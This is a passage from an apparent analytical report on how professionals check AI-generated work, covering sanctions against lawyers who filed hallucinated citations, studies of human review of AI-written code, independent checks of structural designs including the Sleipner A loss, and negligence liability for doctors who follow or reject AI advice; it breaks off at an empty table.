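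He defended that citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search. It showed a real case about credit reporting, with nearly the same name but a different citation. The decision he needed was the first result in the same search, and he had cited it correctly earlier in the lawsuit. People can make this kind of mistake when they check a citation to prove it is right rather than to find out whether it is.

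Failla entered default judgment against Affable, which lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. According to the National Law Review (2026), she later awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who uncovered the errors, after cutting the fees by 10%, largely because Affable's lawyer worked alone and had limited means. Failla entered the default judgment in response to three faulty filings and repeated warnings, so it is a poor guide to what a lawyer risks by filing one unchecked brief.

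In other cases, the person who signed relied on a colleague. Judge Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, describes a motion handled by three people, each of whom could believe that someone else had checked it. A newly hired law clerk did the research with AI tools from Lexis. The New York lawyer in charge asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations but did not check them herself. Local counsel, a Pennsylvania lawyer who had promised the court to take responsibility for his out-of-state colleague's filings, signed without reading the cases.

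The judge's staff found at least eight false citations, while the opposing lawyers had pointed out only one false quotation. The New York lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Local counsel paid nothing but had to send the ruling and his new AI policy to a local lawyers' group. He also arranged to receive future filings, with copies of every authority, at least 48 hours before the deadline, which gives him time to check them but doesn't ensure that he will.

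Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a similar outcome in Delaware. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated citations and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The judge spared local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility. By contrast, Kearney cites a case in which the lawyer who drafted the faulty text with ChatGPT paid $3,000 and the firm that co-signed it paid $10,000. The firm had skipped its usual proofreading because of its "close relationship, long history" with the drafter.

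Lawyers pay even less attention to text they reuse from old documents. In Dec v. Mullin, an immigration appeal decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in March 2026, the petitioner's lawyer cited two cases that did not exist and included a false quotation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), she said she had copied them from another brief that she could no longer locate. Bott's *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (2026) notes that she had once been the chief federal immigration judge. The court found it plausible that she had not used AI herself.

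The false citations were in the section on the standard of review, the rules for how closely an appeals court examines the decision below. Both sides agreed on that standard, so neither had much reason to look up the cases, and opposing counsel missed the errors too. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) quotes the court as saying that opposing counsel's failure also gave it "pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The court only admonished the petitioner's lawyer, because she was contrite and the errors were unintentional and did not affect a disputed point. The same court later sanctioned a lawyer in another immigration appeal, Perez-Castillo v. Blanche. According to Municipal Minute's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026), about half the cases in his brief either did not exist or were wrongly attributed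 to the Seventh Circuit.

Some lawyers file AI drafts without reading them. In a New York case that the National Law Review describes, a brief still contained an AI tool's line introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The plaintiff's lawyer admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one later motion. The judge awarded the defendants $85,056, partly because the plaintiff's motions also repeated rejected arguments and violated a court order.

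### Blaming the deadline

In Davis, the lawyer told the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana that he'd had a busy schedule and three days to answer a motion. He had asked a paralegal to draft the brief and had not reviewed it carefully before filing it at 11 p.m. on the due date. The magistrate judge replied that the lawyer had known about the dispute for weeks, and that checking the citations in Lexis, which he subscribed to, would have taken "only a few minutes". The court had spotted an invented citation in less time than he had to write the brief. The paralegal denied using AI, but the judge considered the source of the errors irrelevant and recommended a $7,500 sanction.

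The New York lawyer in Lifetime Well pointed out that she'd had three business days, including Halloween and Election Day, and had parental duties too. Kearney answered that a lawyer's signature carries the same responsibility "regardless of workflow, staffing model, or internal delegation". He hoped the sanction would teach a lesson to others who take the easy way "hoping to meet economic and time goals". According to Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, an Alabama lawyer said he had rushed a filing at a hospital, where a relative was recovering from surgery, because the court had moved his client's conference to an earlier time.

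Judges in these cases were more willing to reduce a penalty because of what the lawyer did afterwards than because of the deadline. Internet Cases, a law blog, describes a $1,000 fine over invented quotations in an emergency filing, when fines in similar cases typically ran from $1,500 to $15,000. The mitigating factors included the lawyer's prompt admission, his withdrawal of the filing and his enrolment in a course on ethical AI use.

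A check for invented cases does take only a few minutes, but Failla and Kearney both rely on an appeals court ruling that lawyers must read the authorities they cite. By the estimates above, reading thirty decisions takes ten hours. A lawyer with three days and other clients could do all the quick checks and still not have time to read every decision. The two judges did not have to decide how much reading would have been enough for her, because the lawyers before them had skipped the quick checks as well.

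The orders are also weak evidence that deadlines caused the errors, because a lawyer who faces a sanction has a reason to blame a deadline. Affable's lawyer cited another invented case even though he knew the judge was examining his citations, which is hard to explain by lack of time alone.

### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded a total of 1,545 on 4 June, so the list grew by about five cases a day between those dates. Some of that growth may come from better detection or from older decisions added later.

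Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It therefore omits errors that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected or settled before a court discussed them. Charlotin acknowledges that the full set of fake citations is "necessarily wider". The count also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

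The count also includes people who represent themselves. The judge in Davis ran a quick search for August 2025 and found at least eleven federal cases with fictitious citations. Lawyers had made the filings in only three of them.

Detection depends on whether the other side or the court checks the citations. In Leiske v. Kidd, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the defendants identified fictitious citations and fabricated quotations within five days of the plaintiffs' brief. In Dec, opposing counsel found nothing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that courts already have backlogs and too few judges, so a busy court may miss errors that a less busy one would find.

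The database is also likely to overstate the share of invented cases among all errors. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* analysed 342 cases from the database and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. The share in what lawyers file could be much lower if invented cases are caught more often than other errors. Suppose 100 briefs contain an invented case and another 100 cite a real case for the wrong point. If opponents and judges catch half of the first group and 5% of the second, the database gains 50 entries from the first and five from the second. Invented cases then make up 91% of these entries, although both errors were equally common in the briefs.

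### How little has been measured directly

Legal research software searches real documents before it answers, which reduces the risk of invented cases but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If that is the rate per answer and the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has a 16% chance of getting ten answers without hallucinations from the best of these tools and a 2% chance from the worst. Newer versions may do better.

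Recent sanctions orders confirm that the risk exists outside the laboratory. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) notes that the false citations in *Lifetime Well* came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". In *Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (US District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2025), a lawyer's fabricated citations came from Descrybe.AI, another tool built for legal research. These orders don't show whether such tools get less careful checking than a general chatbot, though lawyers have more reason to trust a product sold for legal research.

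A tool's error rate doesn't measure how often lawyers catch its errors. There is very little controlled evidence that directly measures automation bias in lawyers or judges, and writers on legal practice often borrow from experiments on other tasks. *Cognitive Surrender* (Abioye, 2026) applies a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave to litigation. In that study, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems with an AI assistant that the researchers had made wrong half the time. Participants followed the assistant in 93% of cases when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. When the researchers paid participants for accuracy and gave them immediate feedback on each answer, they overrode 42% of the wrong answers instead of 20%.

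Abioye, who works for a company that sells litigation software, adds that time pressure tripled the likelihood of "cognitive surrender", the study's term for adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. A rate of 80% cannot triple, so he must mean some other measure, which he does not identify. The participants were not doing legal work. A lawyer can look up a case, could lose her licence and faces an opponent paid to find her mistakes, all of which should make her more careful. But she also works on much longer documents, which take more effort to check.

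Judges have made such errors too. Bloomberg Law reports that Senator Chuck Grassley publicly criticised two federal judges over faulty rulings, but two known cases are too few to estimate how often judges accept a wrong suggestion.

A direct test would give practising lawyers the same briefs, containing known invented and misused cases, and randomly vary the deadline. Researchers could then compare how many of each each group found, counting the two kinds separately. They could also attribute some briefs to a colleague, as Gaube and colleagues did with medical advice.

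## Checking code, calculations and designs

A lawyer can search the law reports for a case and find that it doesn't exist, but an engineer reviewing a change to a computer program has no published source that lists what each new line of code should be. The engineer has to work out what the change is for, judge whether it does that, and think about what else it might break. Someone checking a bridge has more to go on, because the forces on a structure at rest must balance regardless of what the software reports.

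Most of the data comes from software, partly because many teams develop programs in public, where anyone can see who reviewed each change and what they wrote.

### What tests catch and what reviewers catch

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which is a set of edited lines with a description. Colleagues read it, comment on it and approve it, and someone then merges it into the main program. Automated tests usually run first. They feed the program chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they are good at catching changes that break something that used to work, but they miss faults in situations nobody thought to test. If an AI assistant wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same mistake, in which case the tests will pass.

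*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 77% of the issues that code reviewers found affected how easy the code would be to maintain, such as poor documentation or a clumsy structure. Only 23% were faults in what the program did.

In one file from the experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), a function correctly converts Celsius to kelvin, but its description mentions Fahrenheit. The function would pass a test, but a programmer who later relied on the description could send a temperature in kelvin to a part of the program that expects Fahrenheit.

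Before reading the code, a reviewer can write down what the program should do in one ordinary case and one awkward one, such as an empty list or a missing date. She then traces both cases through the change and considers whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong. She also searches the rest of the program for a function that already does the job, and looks at what the change deletes, because a missing safeguard is easy to overlook. Reviewing a change of sixty lines this way might take about ten minutes.

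### Cues that fluent code lacks

Code reviewers have often saved time by looking for signs that the author was unsure. Voss gives examples in *The Merge Is the Signature*, an essay on code review. A vague variable name suggests that the author was unsure what the variable held. Code that handles an empty list but not a missing one shows which case the author had in mind, so the reviewer knows where to look next. Generated code is equally neat whether it is right or wrong, so it lacks these signs of a tired or uncertain author. Voss bases this on experience and offers no measurements.

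Khojah and colleagues tested whether reviewers check code less carefully when they believe a machine wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, and scanned them in about the same detail. Fourteen participants also used the prompt shown in the label, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against.

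So knowing that code came from an AI does not by itself make people careless. But the participants had up to ten minutes for about 77 lines, nobody was waiting for their approval, and the researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found. The experiment also could not test Voss's point, because the labelled code had the same human cues as the rest.

A code change that reads well can hide duplicated code. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the new functions in each pull request to one busy project resembled functions the program already had. They scored each pull request by its closest match, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.2867 for AI agents, which write and submit changes largely on their own, and 0.1532 for people. If a program contains two versions of the same function, an engineer may later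 fix a fault in one and leave it in the other. A reviewer can easily miss the duplication because she sees the changed lines, while the older version is in a file she has no reason to open.

The researchers also used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments from a wider set of projects. Comments on agents' work showed less anger and disgust than comments on people's work. The researchers suggest that plausible code lowers reviewers' vigilance, but they did not test whether reviewers overlooked the duplicates. The comments may instead have been milder because reviewers see little point in getting angry with a program.

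### Doubling output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm that set the kind of output target discussed earlier. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

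The average active developer at the company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The results are rough because the shares are rounded and may not cover the same months as the totals.

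| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they had not stopped reviewing. But the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The invented reviewer responded in much the same way when her daily target rose from 100 items to 200. However, someone who approves without comment may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong.

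It is harder to say how much of this the target caused. Output barely changed in the month of the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. Developers who never used the tools had the same target. The extra load on reviewers therefore came mainly through AI use, but the study cannot show how many developers would have used AI as heavily without the target.

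### Whether flat rates show sound work

The usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A manager could conclude from these figures that the engineers doubled their output without losing quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence for that, because it depends on the reviewers' decisions. If the code gets worse and the reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can stay the same.

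Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, when faults have had time to appear. He and his colleagues also counted follow-up work. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, which suggests they were busier in general rather than spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

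However, developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. A wrong description or a second copy of a function may cause no trouble for years, and such problems made up 77% of what reviewers found in the study Tufano and colleagues cite. The revert rate is therefore a poor measure of most of what a thinner review would miss. The number of reverts can also rise even when their share of changes does not. For a typical developer at April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimate 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests.

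The firm may also have lost little because its reviews had never caught many serious faults. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) gives this some support. ("LGTM" is short for "looks good to me", a common way to approve a change.) In five large projects, reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. Superficial reviews were 3.5 times as common among these as among those with comments. Yet developers were no more likely to reopen the issue the change was supposed to settle.

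That comparison also has a weakness, because reviewers probably comment less on easy changes, which are less likely to fail. The two groups could therefore have similar results even if careful review was useful.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and that they cannot rule out harm that develops more slowly. That seems right. The flat rates are good evidence that the firm's software did not seriously deteriorate within ten months, but poor evidence that reviewers were still catching errors, because nobody knows how many of the merged changes contained one.

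### Who reads changes written by agents

The figures from Gön and colleagues also show that engineers were approving most changes in those projects without comment before the current wave of coding agents, so a silent approval today does not necessarily mean that AI has made anyone careless. It is more useful to compare reviews of changes by people with reviews of changes by agents in the same projects.

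Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared reviews of code changes made by AI agents and by people. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents in public projects, 61.4% had no recorded review. In projects that had received changes from both agents and people, 8.1% of the agents' reviewed changes had been reviewed only by people, compared with 25.2% of people's reviewed changes.

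Most of this gap disappears when reviews involving both people and AI are included. People then took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' changes and about 31% of all the people's changes. The reviewers' comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. An engineer can request that fix after reading only the test result.

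Public records also miss some checking, because a developer who asks an agent for a change may read it on her own screen before submitting it. This may help explain why recorded review varies so much between tools. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), people left an average of 1.31 comments on each pull request by the agent Copilot and 0.05 on each by Codex. Differences in engineers' trust are unlikely to account for all of that 26-fold gap.

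In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 public projects across three periods: before generative AI took part in reviews, after language models began to comment, and after the arrival of AI agents, which can also search the project and run tools. By the third period, projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually reached decisions on pull requests 2.5 days sooner per thousand lines of code. Those that moved quickly to agents decided 4.5 days sooner by the same measure. Projects that had relied heavily on language models from the start showed no significant change.

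Measuring review time per thousand lines makes reviews of longer changes look faster. A two-day review counts as four days per thousand lines for a 500-line change and two for a 1,000-line change. Agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so some of the gain may come from the measure.

Zhong and colleagues judged quality by "review smells", warning signs in the process such as a missing description or a very large change. They found at least one smell in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed. The share was generally higher where AI took part, reaching up to 94%. Most of the difference came from one smell, which occurs when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will show that smell automatically. The study therefore supports the claim that agents made reviews faster without making them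 better, but it doesn't show that more faults got through.

Human reviewers sometimes add little. When agents started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, the reviewer wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The reviewer had judged whether the fix looked acceptable, which is the easier question that Bainbridge thought an overloaded operator would fall back on.

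### Changes that reviewers reject or hold up

Reviewers reject a lot of agents' work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,799 agent-written pull requests that had at least one human comment. Reviewers had rejected 3,620 (37%).

Only some rejections are caught errors. Peralta and colleagues read 353 of the rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Faults therefore account for between 36% and 69% of rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were due to faults. This means reviewers stopped faulty code in 13% to 25% of the agents' pull requests. We cannot calculate what share of the faulty code they caught without knowing how many of the merged pull requests were faulty. In 79.1%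 of the merged pull requests they read, the researchers found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests (proposed code changes), found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Contributors abandoned 34.9% of the AI-reviewed requests and 21.6% of the human-reviewed ones. The AI reviewers may have given unhelpful feedback, or people may have ignored changes they never wanted.

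At the company with the doubled target, He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments after the target was set and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. This agrees with the longer looking times that Khojah and colleagues recorded. Reviewers seem to take extra care with AI-written code when they read it, but the company's reviewers read a smaller share of the code.

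Careful review also delays colleagues' work. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes on which a person commented took at least 63 hours to finish. That minimum rose to 114 hours at the surge's peak and was 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review. An engineer who insists on a full check can see that other changes finish sooner without one.

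### Starting from an AI reviewer's list

An AI review could make the engineer's check quicker by showing her where to look. Tufano and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 29 developers, who reviewed small programs containing planted faults. The developers did some reviews with a list of problems from GPT-4, some with a complete list of the planted faults, which they believed a machine had written, and the rest with no list.

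Developers given GPT-4's list of review points kept 89% of them in their own reviews and focused on the places the list mentioned. They reported more minor problems than developers without a list, but no more serious ones. Relying on such a list carries the same risk of omission errors that radiologists face with an unmarked scan.

Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each point and check it against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports a similar result from working teams, where developers marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved but the average time to close a pull request rose from five hours 52 minutes to eight hours 20 minutes. Newer systems may give better lists, but an engineer with sixty changes would still have to check each point or defer to one machine's review of another's work.

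Companies that sell coding and review tools publish many figures on defects and trust, which are best treated as leads to check. In a survey cited by Voss, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. That is a reason to look for faults, but the survey measured opinion, and it came from Sonar, which sells code-quality software and benefits if its customers are worried. A buyer should ask how the company chose its sample, what it counted as a defect and how often human-written code had the same defect.

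Reviewers can also limit how much they have to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, argues that projects should show the risk of a generated change, and the evidence that it works, before anyone reviews it. If a reviewer with ten minutes can see that a change affects the payment system and that nobody has tested it with a failed payment, she knows to check that case first.

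### Independent checks on a physical design

An engineer can check a physical design without following the designer's reasoning. In an independent check, she starts from the drawings and the loads the structure must carry, calculates some of the results herself, and then compares them with the designer's. Because she makes her own judgement first, a confident report cannot sway her initial answer.

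The quickest version is a load balance. Suppose a floor measures 10 metres by 8 and carries 5 kilonewtons per square metre (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms). The total load is 400 kilonewtons, so the columns must push up with a total of 400 kilonewtons. If the program's column forces add up to 320, some of the load is missing from the model. The sum takes a minute, but it will not show whether the designer chose the wrong load or the program divided the right total incorrectly among the columns.

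A hand calculation tests a single part. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load is trying to bend it, is

bending moment = load per metre × span² / 8

An 8-metre beam carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre has a bending moment of 160 kilonewton-metres. If the program reports 40, the engineer has reason to stop. The program would correctly calculate 40 if the model contained an extra support halfway along the beam, which is an easy mistake to make on a screen.

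When a structure is too complicated to check adequately with a hand calculation, a second engineer can build a separate model, preferably with different software. She has to build it from the drawings, because importing the first engineer's file would also import its mistakes. Similarly, an AI system asked to check a calculation it drafted can repeat its own mistakes. Even separate models will give the same wrong answer if both rely on the same faulty soil report.

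An omitted load is harder to catch than a wrong one. A language model could draft a calculation for a light roof that gets every sum right but leaves out wind uplift. The engineer should therefore list the loads she expects, including those during construction, before she opens the draft.

A load balance and a few hand calculations may take less than an hour, while a second model can take days. If an office doubles the number of designs it issues, the second model is the check it is most likely to drop. The engineer whose seal is on the drawings then has to decide which parts to check in the remaining time, and she should begin with those whose failure would bring down the rest.

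### The loss of Sleipner A

Engineers relied on mistaken computer results long before language models existed. In August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger. Crews were lowering it in the water to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall failed and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it.

The base was a cluster of tall concrete cells. Seawater filled the small three-sided spaces between them and pressed on the walls. The designers had calculated the forces by finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into many small pieces and works out how each affects its neighbours. The pieces they used for these walls represented them badly, so the analysis underestimated the shear forces, which act to slice through a wall near its supports, by about 47%. The true forces were nearly twice the calculated ones.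 SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that investigated the loss, attributed it to this error combined with poorly anchored steel reinforcement at a critical point.

A hand calculation can expose an error of that size. Suppose, for simplicity, that a wall spans 4 metres between its supports, 60 metres below the surface, where the water pressure is about 600 kilonewtons per square metre. A strip of wall 1 metre high carries 2,400 kilonewtons, and each support takes half, or 1,200. A computer analysis that underestimated this force by 47% would report about 640. The real walls had thicker ends and met at angles, so a hand calculation would have been less exact, but it would still have shown that the computer's figure was only about half the correct value.

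We now know which wall failed, but a checker in 1991 would have had many walls and joints to choose from and might have spent her hour on a different one. The known cause also does not show that anyone was short of time. Sleipner A is good evidence that experienced engineers can build from a wrong computer result, but it is not evidence about whether a deadline makes that more likely.

None of the code review studies involved civil, structural or mechanical engineers, so they cannot fill that gap. Design offices also tend to keep their checking records private, so researchers have far less data on them than on public software projects. Engineers who check AI-drafted calculations may catch more errors than code reviewers do, because they can compare the results with their own hand calculations. But they may catch fewer, because they cannot test a building over and over before people occupy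 it.

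## Who is liable when an unchecked suggestion causes harm

A radiologist who signs a report, a lawyer who signs a brief and an engineer who seals a drawing each vouch for the work as a qualified professional. When the work is wrong, the injured person usually makes a claim against that professional first. But the employer that set the pace of work or the supplier that wrote the software may end up paying.

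Courts have barely begun to deal with cases in which clinicians accepted AI suggestions. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says that courts have not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI. NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*. For now, the best guide is the general law of negligence, which courts have long applied to tired and overworked people.

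### One scan at the end of a full list

To win a negligence claim, a patient has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused him damage.

Suppose a radiologist reaches the last of 100 chest scans at 6:50 p.m. The software's draft report describes the lungs as clear, and she signs it after a glance at the image. The image shows a small tumour, which another hospital finds fourteen months later, after it has spread.

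Duty is the easy step. By taking on the reading of his scan, she owed the patient reasonable care, even though they never met.

The radiologist breached that duty if she fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent radiologist. Missing the tumour does not prove this, because competent radiologists miss some tumours. The patient would need an expert to testify that a competent reader would have looked longer and reported it. If a competent reader would have seen the tumour, her legal position is much the same whether she missed it because of automation bias or another cause, such as hunger.

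Causation has two parts, and the first requires the patient to show that a proper reading would probably have found the tumour. In the earlier invented example, a full check catches 90% of errors, which easily meets that standard. But if this tumour was so faint that a careful radiologist would have found it only 40% of the time, his claim may fail even though his own radiologist barely looked. The case for liability is therefore weakest for subtle errors, which a hurried reviewer is also most likely to miss.

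Second, he has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

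Damage includes extra treatment, lost earnings and pain. A patient whose radiologist missed a tumour would have little to claim for if it turned out to be harmless, however carelessly she had read the scan. Likewise, an engineer who approves forty changes without reading them owes no compensation if the changes are all sound.

### Whether a full list is an excuse

The radiologist would probably argue that nobody could have read 100 scans properly that day. At six minutes each, they would have taken ten hours.

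English courts give some weight to time pressure when deciding whether a clinician was negligent. In Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1986), the Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor must meet the standard of the post he fills, however inexperienced he is. But Lord Justice Mustill added that when an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once, a court should not lightly treat one mistake as negligence. In Mulholland v Medway NHS Foundation Trust (2015), the High Court also took account of how busy an emergency department was.

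A list that is overfull every weekday is harder to call an emergency, because both the hospital and the radiologist can expect it. Unlike a doctor with two collapsing patients, she can also stop at the 80th scan and tell the department that 20 remain unread. The delay may harm someone, but the department will know which scans still need a reader, whereas an unchecked report looks finished once she signs it. If she had warned her manager in writing and he had told her to carry on, the warning would help her defence and strengthen a claim against the hospital.

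She might also argue that everyone in her department works this way. In England, the Bolam case (1957) protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The Bolitho case (1997) added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. An expert could defend a published policy of letting software clear low-risk scans without anyone reading them. It would be much harder to defend a doctor who signed a report as though she had read the scan when she hadn't.

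In two American cases, following custom did not protect the defendants from liability. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court found the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. In Helling v. Carey (1974), Washington's supreme court found two eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a quick, cheap and harmless pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. Helling is unusual because American courts have generally given medical custom more weight. But looking up a citation is also quick, cheap and harmless, so lawyers who skip it would be unwise to rely on custom as a defense.

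Computer records could settle many of the factual disputes. They might show that the scan was open for twelve seconds, which is strong evidence against the radiologist. They would also provide evidence against the hospital by showing that she signed 99 other reports that day and that her manager received the totals every week.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

A doctor who receives a suggestion can follow or reject it, and it can be right or wrong.

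| | The doctor follows it | The doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Little exposure, even if she never checked it | Exposed if the patient suffers harm, because the record shows that she overruled a correct warning |
| The advice is wrong | Exposed if a competent doctor would have caught the error | Usually little exposure, though she has spent time on it |

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes how a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Using AI is not yet customary in most of medicine, so a doctor is not negligent merely for lacking an AI tool. Once a hospital installs one, though, every disagreement between the doctor and the tool goes on record.

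Price and colleagues, a group of legal scholars, argued that US law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI recommendations, because courts judge doctors against established practice. A doctor who gave a non-standard drug dose on an AI's advice would then risk liability if the dose harmed the patient.

### What mock jurors decide

US juries decide many malpractice cases, so researchers have asked the public versions of this question. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient then came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts usually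 rely on a medical expert they appoint.

The patient in the story has ovarian cancer, and the AI recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or a non-standard one. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI recommended | Doctor's decision | US public | German public | German doctors |
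|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was non-standard, they rated accepting and rejecting it as about equally reasonable, which counts against the prediction by Price and colleagues.

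In the US figures, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI agreed and 5.03 if it did not. For a doctor who gave the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. Agreement therefore added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added 0.29. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose scored lowest because they gained neither increase.

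These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and every average was above the midpoint, so participants tended to judge even the least popular decision reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded many recruits, including nearly half of the US sample, for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues found larger effects in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality. In one of the two cases, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

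| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
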